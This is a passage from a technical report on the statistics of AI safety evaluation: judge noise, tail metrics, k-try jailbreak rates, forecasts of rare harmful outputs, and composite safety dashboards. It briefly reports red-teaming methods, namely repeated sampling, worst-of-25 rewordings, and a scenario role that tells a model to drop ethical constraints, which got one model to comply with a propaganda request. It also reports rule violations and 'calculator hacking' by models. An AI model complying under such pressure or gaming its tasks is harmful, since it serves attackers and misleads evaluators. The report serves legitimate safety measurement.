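where A reflects how the models' relative scores vary between items, B how judges differ over the models, and C what remains. Adding items does nothing to B. With one judge and 30 items, the smallest detectable difference between two models was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. With infinitely many items, it would still be between 0.40 and 1.09.

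Anand found that B almost vanished when judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. Pairwise comparison creates its own bias, since a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. It also provides no severity scores, so it can't be used to calculate a percentile or CVaR.

How much judges matter varies between evaluations. In its default setting, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94 percent of the variance of a benchmark score to differences between judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that sampling new responses caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the judging, but it used the same three judges each time, so this comparison does not measure the effect of changing judges.

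All these decompositions concern average scores. Random scoring noise tends to cancel out in an average, but it makes the tail look worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), noise between repeated judgments of the same question accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance in judges' scores.

Suppose that every response has a true severity of 2 and the judge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean will be close to 2, but the measured p95 will be about 3.6 and CVaR about 4.1. Adding items will make these figures more precise but won't bring them closer to the true value of 2. If the judge scores each response four times and the evaluator averages the four scores, the p95 falls to 2.8 and CVaR to 3.0. The repeated scores must be for the same response, because averaging over new responses would measure expected severity instead.

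## Forecasts of rare harmful outputs: tail figures that depend on the number of tries

A measured p95 stabilizes as testers collect more scores, but a maximum can keep rising as long as the model can produce worse responses than those already sampled. If one response in 1,000 gets the top severity score of 10, a test with 100 responses has about a 10 percent chance of recording a 10, while a test with 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. The two tests would usually report different worst cases for the same model, so a worst case means little without the number of items tested and the number of responses sampled for each.

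The same is true of a k-try rate, the share of items that get at least one harmful response when a tester samples k responses to each. Such rates are common in research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because an attacker can ask again after a refusal.

### Ten tries at one item, or one try at ten items

Suppose every item in a suite has a per-query risk of 0.1. The chance that ten independent responses to an item are all harmless is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so 65 percent of items are expected to produce at least one harmful response in ten tries. In a second suite, a tenth of the items have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, so the rate is 10 percent however many tries are made.

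| | Every item has risk 0.1 | A tenth of items have risk 1, the rest 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try at a random item | 10% | 10% |
| Ten tries at a random item | 65% | 10% |
| One try at each of ten random items | 65% | 65% |

The last row is the same for both suites because each new item has a 10 percent chance of drawing a harmful response, however the risk is spread across items. The single-try rate is therefore enough to calculate the risk over many different queries, but not the risk from repeating one query.

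For an item with risk p, the chance of a harmful response within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate for a whole dataset as the average of this chance over its items. If we know only the average risk r, the k-try rate could be anywhere from r to 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, and the two suites above are at the two ends of that range. For an average risk of 1 percent and 100 tries, the range is 1 to 63 percent. The subsets' single-try averages are therefore not enough to calculate a k-try rate.

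The subsets' k-try rates can be averaged exactly, as exceedance rates can, if every subset used the same k. With k fixed, each item's value, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, depends only on that item's risk p. If testers gave each medical item 10 tries and each financial item 100, the average of the two rates would not be the rate for either 10 or 100 tries.

Publishing a count for each item avoids the problem. If an item drew s harmful responses in b samples, Kazdan and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of its k-try rate, taken from earlier work on code generation:

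1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from b. This is the share of all possible sets of k responses that include a harmful one. With 2 harmful responses in 20, the estimate for ten tries is 76 percent. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 65 percent, and that shortcut is too low on average. Anyone who has the counts can calculate the rate for any k up to b, with any subset weights.

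Beyond b samples, the answer depends on the items that have not yet failed. Take 100 items that each have a risk of 1 in 1,000. A test with ten samples per item has a 37 percent chance of producing no harmful responses, although practically every item would fail within 10,000 tries. Kazdan and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a beta distribution to the spread of risks across items, and they concentrate their samples on the items with the fewest successes so far. On three datasets, including the harmful requests of AdvBench, their predictions were closer to the truth than those of older methods, one of which often predicted rates above 100 percent. But a fitted curve may have the wrong shape near zero, where it matters most for large k. With 10,000 samples per problem, the researchers could not check risks much below 1 in 10,000.

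All these formulas assume that tries are independent and have the same failure probability, so they don't apply to an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. The test conditions also have to stay fixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are. Reports of a k-try rate should state both k and the temperature.

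### Five models and 10,000 answers per request

Angell and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT test from the first section on five models, without any jailbreak. The table compares one greedy response, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy response | Within 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
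| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when only the greedy response is scored. When Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, the harmful-answer rates within 100 tries were 11 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 17 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether a person sends a request a few times or a script sends it thousands of times.

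Testing more wordings of a request also adds tries. In the same test, replacing each request with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the rates of harmful output within 100 tries to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating over three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, which draws from a source where harmful answers are more common and then reweights the results to recover the original model's probabilities. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the method could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

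These estimates are hard to check for the smallest risks. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated risk of 0.001, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer. One published estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

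### Extrapolating from the ten highest risks

A developer with estimates for 1,000 queries may want to forecast the worst of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the per-query risk an elicitation probability, and observed that the largest of these probabilities often grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

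The method converts each risk p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to the ten points and extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory justifies this extrapolation and also underlies the generalised Pareto fits in Zhou's toxicity study.

A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the next values are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27.

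| One query in | Has a risk of at least | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast the highest per-query risk among n queries, the share of queries with a risk above a threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each sampled once, produces the harmful output. This last chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

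For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Estimating every risk by sampling would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used a measure they could calculate directly, the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful answer.

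The forecast of the highest risk was within a factor of ten of the real value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the average was still 1.7, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

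A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers and counted one as harmful if it contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the risks were much higher. Better estimates of each query's risk could improve the forecasts further. Angell and colleagues offer their estimates for this purpose, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests a similar use for its own method.

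### Queries unlike those in the test

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They note that attackers adapt and users find new applications for a model, but they did not test either change.

Even with a single distribution, a small evaluation set can miss a rare kind of query that the deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the probability of this. If a kind of query makes up a share ε of the distribution, the chance that m evaluation queries include none and n deployment queries include at least one is

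(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

If a kind of query makes up one in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that it will be absent from 1,000 evaluation queries but appear among 100,000 deployment queries. In that case, the ten highest evaluation scores all come from common kinds of query, and a line through them may carry no information about the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The risk was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest actual risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

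Those evaluation sets had only 44 prompts, and forecasts can also be too high, which is less dangerous than being too low. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and deployments of 50,000, the forecast was too high on average for four of five scores, including the Detoxify toxicity score. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores approach a ceiling while the fitted line continues past it. For a score based on offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. Because the error varies in both size and direction, a developer cannot correct it by adding a standard safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its highest risks fall on a predictable line. A version of this training that changes the model very little cut the squared forecast error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

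OpenAI has tested how well earlier queries represent later ones in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with one released model, regenerated the next response with its successor, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the successor's release, they counted the same kinds in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

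The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was predicted in 1.7 per 100,000 responses and observed in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the change in queries would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. This is encouraging for Jones's assumption for ordinary users, but it is little evidence about determined attackers. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed.

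This method counts events without extrapolating. Williams and colleagues set their detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that limit could occur about 3,000 times in 100 million responses.

The choice of prompt distribution can determine the estimated probability of a rare behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts generated from a helper model's vocabulary cause extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimates vary substantially with the helper model. The paper calls them reference measures and warns against reading them as rates in deployment. Two such probabilities are comparable only if they come from the same prompt generator, and pooling results across generators requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

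### Combining maxima

The largest of the subset maxima is the highest score so far, but a forecast of the highest score among future queries requires more from each subset. If the queries are independent, the chance that all n₁ queries of the first kind score at or below x is F₁(x) to the power n₁. Multiplying over the subsets gives

P(overall maximum ≤ x) = F₁(x)^n₁ × F₂(x)^n₂ × ….

Suppose the per-query risk score exceeds 0.5 for one medical query in 1,000 and one financial query in 100,000, and a service expects 1,000 medical and 100,000 financial queries. Each subset has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one query above 0.5. The chance that at least one subset does is 1 − 0.37 × 0.37, or 86 percent, but averaging the two chances gives only 63 percent. Evaluators need to publish only each subset's exceedance rate at 0.5, and anyone can then repeat the calculation with the query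 numbers they expect.

Angell and colleagues use the formula with a single distribution. They randomly assigned 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to an evaluation set and used it to predict the chance that the worst query among the other 70 percent would exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. A measured F also reaches 1 at the highest score in the evaluation set, so the formula gives a zero chance of any worse score, regardless of the number of queries.

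Jones's fitted lines can extend beyond that highest score, and they can be combined across subsets. Each subset's line gives the expected number of its future queries above any level of risk. The forecast for the whole is the level at which these numbers add up to one, which is at least as high as the largest subset forecast. If two subsets both follow the line in the table above and expect 10,000 queries each, each has a forecast of 0.0056, but the forecast for all 20,000 queries is 0.0086. Others can do this calculation if a developer publishes the slope and intercept of each line, but not from the subset forecasts alone.

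### Expected events and the chance of at least one

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output will produce one on average, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63 percent. The average is higher because there is a 26 percent chance of two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one as the number of queries times the risk, which works only when the product is well below 1. When the product is 0.1, the approximation gives 10 percent and the actual chance is 9.5 percent, but when it is 3, the approximation gives 300 percent and the actual chance is 95 percent.

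Expected numbers of harmful outputs add across subsets whether or not the failures are independent. If the expected number is 0.5 in each of two subsets, it is 1 for the two combined. The chance of at least one harmful output is 39 percent for each subset and 63 percent for the two combined, but the combined figure assumes independence. In an extreme case, a software fault might have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and make all of a million responses harmful if it did. The expected number of harmful outputs would again be 1, but the chance of any would be one in a million.

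The expected number of harmful outputs is a suitable measure for harms that accumulate, such as bad medical advice to many separate users. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one is the better measure, and developers should report it with their assumption about whether failures are independent.

### Worst-of-k scores

Some evaluations sample k responses to each item, take the worst score for each item, and average those scores over the items. If three responses to an item have severity scores of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the worst of three is 6. The worst of two, averaged over the three possible pairs, is 4.7. The score gets worse as k grows, even though the model stays the same.

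HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians, is a prominent example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, highlights HealthBench's finding that worst-case performance is a third lower, but the survey's summary does not give the number of responses. Readers need that number to interpret the drop, because a model that lost a third of its score over three responses would be much less consistent than one that lost a third over a hundred.

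*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the worst of three responses as its main measure of misalignment and repeats the analysis with the mean of three. For one model tested on questions about images, the worst-of-three score was 70.7 and the mean was 55.2. The trends across models were the same with both measures, so the choice affected the scores but not the conclusions. However, an evaluator who compared the 70.7 with another study's mean could mistake the difference in method for a difference in safety.

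Like k-try rates, worst-of-k averages can be combined across subsets if k is the same for all of them. They are also sensitive to scoring errors, because the worst score is often one that the judge set too high by chance. In the previous section's example of a noisy judge, where every response has a true severity of 2, the worst of three scores averages 2.8 and the worst of sixteen averages 3.8.

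## Composite safety scores: an agent reliability index and a dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

Most safety benchmarks record whether a response fails but not how badly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or only on pass-fail proportions. Thirty-six distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard or earlier research.

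A pass-fail proportion is an exceedance rate, so it combines exactly across subsets. But an insult and a usable plan for an attack each count as one failure. Of the 210 benchmarks, 198 mention uncertainty in some form, mostly in disclaimers, but the typical benchmark reports its rate without a confidence interval.

A failure rate also doesn't account for how often people make the request, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying it by that frequency. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 95.1 percent of the hateful or toxic ones. Given how common such requests are in WildChat, this comes to about 1.1 unrefused self-harm requests and 6.9 unrefused hateful or toxic requests per 100,000 queries. This method weights results by expected use instead of by item count.

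Severity levels need numerical values before anyone can average them, and the choice of values affects the result. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to assign values to four levels of need, and arrived at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level then counts as much as ten at the second-lowest, instead of the three it would equal if the values were evenly spaced.

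### A reliability index that leaves safety out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | What it measures | Part of the overall score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, steps and cost | Yes, one third |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded | Yes, one third |
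| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Yes, one third |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | No |

Even the first three depend on the order of the calculation. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The index averages this over tasks. Of two agents with 60 percent accuracy, one that always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task scores 0.04.

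Robustness is a ratio of accuracies, capped at 1, so averaging the ratios for subsets does not generally give the ratio for the whole set. Suppose reworded instructions leave accuracy at 0.9 on one subset and cut it from 0.1 to 0.05 on another of equal size. The two ratios are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, but the ratio for both subsets together is 0.95. If evaluators publish the accuracies, others can calculate the combined ratio.

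The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E[severity given violation].

The first factor is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one rule, and the second is the mean severity of those tasks. GPT-4o rates the violations in the record of each task. A task's severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its worst violation is rated low, medium or high.

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average because violations are tail events. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves safely would have only a slightly lower average.

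A rare but severe violation lowers the safety score very little. A 1 percent chance of a violation with severity 1 gives 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and a certain violation with severity 0.01 gives the same score, 1 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. Multiplying the share of violations by their mean severity gives the mean severity over all tasks, with clean tasks counted as 0. The safety score is therefore one minus an ordinary mean. It combines exactly across subsets, but like any mean, it can hide a rare disaster.

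On the study's scale, one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores the same as four low-severity ones. CVaR would distinguish the previous pair but not these two cases, because all their violations fall within the worst 5 percent of tasks.

The protection has to come from a hard limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset. Rabanser and colleagues say they treat any deterioration in their safety metrics as a hard constraint. Taken literally, this rule can reject an improvement. Suppose an agent commits ten violations in 100 tasks, eight of low severity and two of high. Their mean severity is 0.4, and the safety score is 0.96. A new version commits only the two high-severity violations. The safety score rises to 0.98, but mean severity rises to 1, which counts as a deterioration in the index.

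A limit on the share of tasks with a high-severity violation does not have this problem. It is also closer to the aviation practice that Rabanser and colleagues cite, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### What the agents did

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors.

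Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Safety improved more, as the newest frontier models broke the rules markedly less often, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

Twenty-six tasks are too few to enforce a strict limit. If a model had no violations on 26 independent tasks, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Running the same tasks again does not fix this, because it adds no new situations.

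The severity values also make the reported violations look milder than the judge's labels would. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and give exposed personal data as an example, but the conversion counts such a score as medium, with a value of 0.5.

The Princeton University group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends to the US standards agency that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average. This advice does not depend on the formula. With the distribution, readers can tell one serious violation from four minor ones.

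### Where to put a hard limit

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that for any weighted average with positive weights, one system can beat another while being worse on a critical dimension. For example, with three equal weights, a system that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67 and beats a system that scores 0.6 on everything, even if the 0 is for safety. The paper concludes that evaluators may use a composite score to rank systems that have already met the safety requirements, but should not use it to decide whether systems meet them.

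Several agent benchmarks set limits within each task, and good work on the rest of the task can't make up for breaking one. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a machining task in which a tool collision sets the score to 0, however closely the finished part matches the design. *SQBench* (2026) ranks agents by strict passes, which require full completion and no risk penalty. It also calculates completion minus the penalty, but uses that score only for diagnosis.

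*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies the score for a task by a safety factor, which it describes as a gate. The factor is an average over three kinds of rules, covering tools, resources and information flow. An agent that completely disregards one kind and respects the other two has a factor of 0.67, so it keeps two-thirds of its score.

Even with a strict gate on each task, an agent can offset failures on some tasks by succeeding on others. Suppose one agent finishes all 100 machining tasks but causes a collision in ten of them, while another never causes a collision but fails to finish 15. The first scores 90 percent and the second 85 percent. If collisions are unacceptable, the evaluation also needs a limit on the number of tasks with a collision.

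### One request on the EU Code dashboard

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) includes worst cases in the score itself. Its dashboard covers the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores safer, so the worst case is the lowest score.

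One item asks for an AI that produces propaganda to divide society by gender. Llama 4 Maverick refused the request in its published wording, but this response does not count towards the score because models may have seen public benchmark items in training. The pipeline also presents each request in four altered forms: reworded, in a different tone, reframed as a question or a list of steps, and with a follow-up asking the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, it places each request in a realistic scenario with background documents and a role for the model. Llama 4 Maverick complied with the propaganda request in this form.

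Suppose the model scored 100 on all four altered forms and 0 in the scenario. There are three ways to score the item:

| Rule | Item score |
| --- | --- |
| Mean of the five conditions | 80 |
| Mean of the two stages (altered forms, scenario) | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 |

Emmerson and colleagues say that all conditions contribute to their average. Their published averages are means of the two stages, so the single scenario has as much weight as the four altered forms together. Dashboard users can switch between the average and the worst-case score, which is 15 to 37 points lower across the 18 models.

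| Model | Altered forms | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 have nearly the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower, so its bad responses must be spread over more items. The tie depends on the stage weights. If all five conditions counted equally, Gemma would lead 76.1 to 72.5.

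### From items to a grade

The dashboard next averages over items and benchmarks. In the published worst-case view, each category score is the unweighted mean of its benchmark scores, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the four category scores. Loss of control has only one benchmark, so it makes up a quarter of the overall score, while each of the eleven manipulation benchmarks makes up about 2 percent.

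Some benchmarks appear only for diagnosis. One measures how often models refuse legitimate security questions. Without such a check, a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence.

Averaging over benchmarks can hide a poor result even in the worst-case view. Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench's chemical and biological requests, the highest of the nine providers, but 24.6 on SOSBench, which asks for CBRN help specific enough to be useful in practice. These average to a category score of 60.9, which the dashboard grades as B−. Taking the minimum over versions of a request prevents a good response to one version from offsetting a bad response to another, but a high HarmBench score can still offset a low SOSBench score.

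Users can also adjust the score for capability, on the reasoning that risk depends on what a model can do as well as how it behaves. If s is the safety score and c is the model's score on a general capability index, the adjusted score is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where the user chooses w between 0 and 1. Take a model with a safety score of 73 and a capability of 60, and another with 50 and 20. At w = 0, the first leads by 73 to 50. At w = 0.5, the second leads by 63 to 54, and the order changes at a w of about 0.35. Nothing about either model's behaviour has changed.

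The order of the steps matters here too. Suppose a model with a capability of 60 scores 100 in two categories and 0 in the other two. Its mean is 50, which the formula turns into 45 at w = 0.5. Applying the formula to each category before averaging gives 32.

Finally, the dashboard converts the score to one of fifteen grades from F− to A+. The published grades fit equal bands of about 6.7 points. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is a B+, but 73.2 would be a B. Sampling error is larger than this 0.3-point difference. If one model's item scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when most are near 0 or 100, the 95 percent interval for a plain average over 1,188 items extends about 2.3 points either way. Unequal weights would usually widen the interval.

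### Minimum first or average first

The worst-case score is the mean of the item minima. An evaluator could instead average each condition over the items and report the lowest of those means. The two can be far apart:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The lowest condition mean is 50, while the mean of the item minima is 0. The mean of the minima can never exceed the lowest condition mean, because each item's minimum is at most its score under any given condition. The mean of the minima suits a setting where a user can try every version of a request until one works. The lowest condition mean suits a setting where one condition applies to all requests, such as a product that gives the model a fixed role.

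The mean of item minima and the lowest condition mean also behave differently when subsets are pooled. An item's minimum depends on that item alone, so the subset means of these minima, weighted by subset size, average to the exact pooled value if every subset uses the same conditions. This doesn't always work for the lowest condition mean. If one subset has condition means of 100 and 50, and an equally large one has 50 and 100, the lowest mean is 50 in each, but both condition means are 75 in the pool. Averaging the subsets' lowest means can therefore understate the pooled figure but never overstate it. Publishing every condition mean for every subset solves the problem.

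Adding conditions can lower an item's minimum but never raise it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of scoring 0 under each condition, independently of the others, and otherwise scores 100. Its expected worst-case score across k conditions is then 100 × 0.9ᵏ.

| Conditions | Expected worst-case score | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | A |
| 5 | 59 | C+ |
| 10 | 35 | D+ |
| 20 | 12 | F |

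If the model instead failed on the same tenth of the items under every condition, its score would still be 90 and its grade an A. As with k-try rates, a worst-case score has no clear meaning without the number of conditions. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models have results for every condition, since a missing result can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged.

A minimum is also sensitive to faulty conditions, because a single unfair condition may determine the result, whereas an average would dilute it. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater compare 96 altered items with the originals. The rater found that 83 percent still tested the same harm, but only 67 percent of those about manipulation did. In the propaganda scenario, the generated role included an instruction to work without ethical constraints, even though the instructions for writing scenarios ruled out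 any guidance on conduct.

### Arithmetic, geometric or root mean square

Besides the arithmetic mean and the minimum, an index can use a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores, or a root mean square, which gives more weight to high ones. For component scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the arithmetic mean is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the root mean square is 0.75. The root mean square emphasised the worst values in SHARP because high scores there meant more harm. On a scale where high scores are good, it gives more weight to strengths and plays down weaknesses.

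Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, compare these rules on a composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. They use two models that predict whether borrowers will repay, tested on 300 cases from a well-known German dataset. For the simpler model, a logistic regression, the results are:

| Averaging rule | Score | 95 percent interval | Against a threshold of 0.65 |
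| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | 0.535 | 0.492 to 0.567 | Fail |
| Arithmetic | 0.631 | 0.603 to 0.661 | Undecided |
| Root mean square | 0.699 | 0.678 to 0.725 | Pass |

The threshold of 0.65 is invented, but the verdicts follow a rule that Sokolov and colleagues propose: pass if the whole interval is above the threshold, fail if it is all below, and undecided otherwise. The intervals do not overlap. Going from the geometric mean to the root mean square moves the score by 0.164, more than twice the width of the widest interval. Replacing the logistic regression with the random forest raises the arithmetic score by only 0.041. An interval for sampling error therefore covers a small part of the uncertainty if the averaging rule is still open, so an evaluator should fix the rule before seeing any results.

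The intervals come from a bootstrap that recalculates every component on the same resampled cases, because the components' errors are correlated. In this example, ignoring the correlations changes the interval widths by at most about 3 percent. Correlation matters more when Sokolov and colleagues multiply the scores of two models to represent a chain of two agents. The interval for the product runs from 0.787 to 0.867, and treating the two scores as independent would make it 24 percent too narrow.

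Aggregation rules that give more weight to low scores can let a few items strongly influence the result. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a 498-task benchmark that uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/x over all scores x. Depending on the agent, the ten worst tasks account for 58.5 to 82.8 percent of that sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a score of 0.00134 accounts for 33.6 percent. By these figures, removing that task would raise the overall score from about 0.22 to 0.34. The paper describes penalising such failures as reasonable, but a difference in rank may reflect only a few of them.

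The most extreme composite is the minimum, which equals the lowest component score. If one component is clearly the lowest, the minimum has the same uncertainty as that component, but standard methods for estimating uncertainty become unreliable when two are nearly tied. Sokolov and colleagues adjusted their test until accuracy and robustness crossed, and the bootstrap interval became narrower than the usual large-sample interval, by 27 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. Neither interval is guaranteed to be valid at a tie, so they recommend looking at the intervals for the individual components.

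The lowest measured score also underestimates the true minimum, on average, when components are nearly tied. If two components both have a true score of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lower measured score averages 0.783. With four such components, the lowest averages 0.769. A provider with four categories at a true score of 0.80 would therefore have a lower measured minimum, on average, than a provider with one category at 0.80 and three far above it.

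### Lower percentiles and critical tasks

A less extreme option is to report several summaries of the subtask scores side by side. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this when comparing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with their base models. The safety part has ten subtasks, such as self-harm and cybercrime. Domain experts chose three as critical before seeing any results.

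| Summary of the safety subtasks | Reasoning model minus base model |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | −2.9 |
| Median | −2.1 |
| 10th percentile | −7.0 |
| Worst subtask | −11.3 |
| Three critical subtasks | −6.1 |

Negative numbers mean the reasoning models did worse. Every summary has the same sign, so the conclusion does not depend on using the mean. But the gap is about twice as large on the critical subtasks as on average, and nearly four times as large on the worst one.

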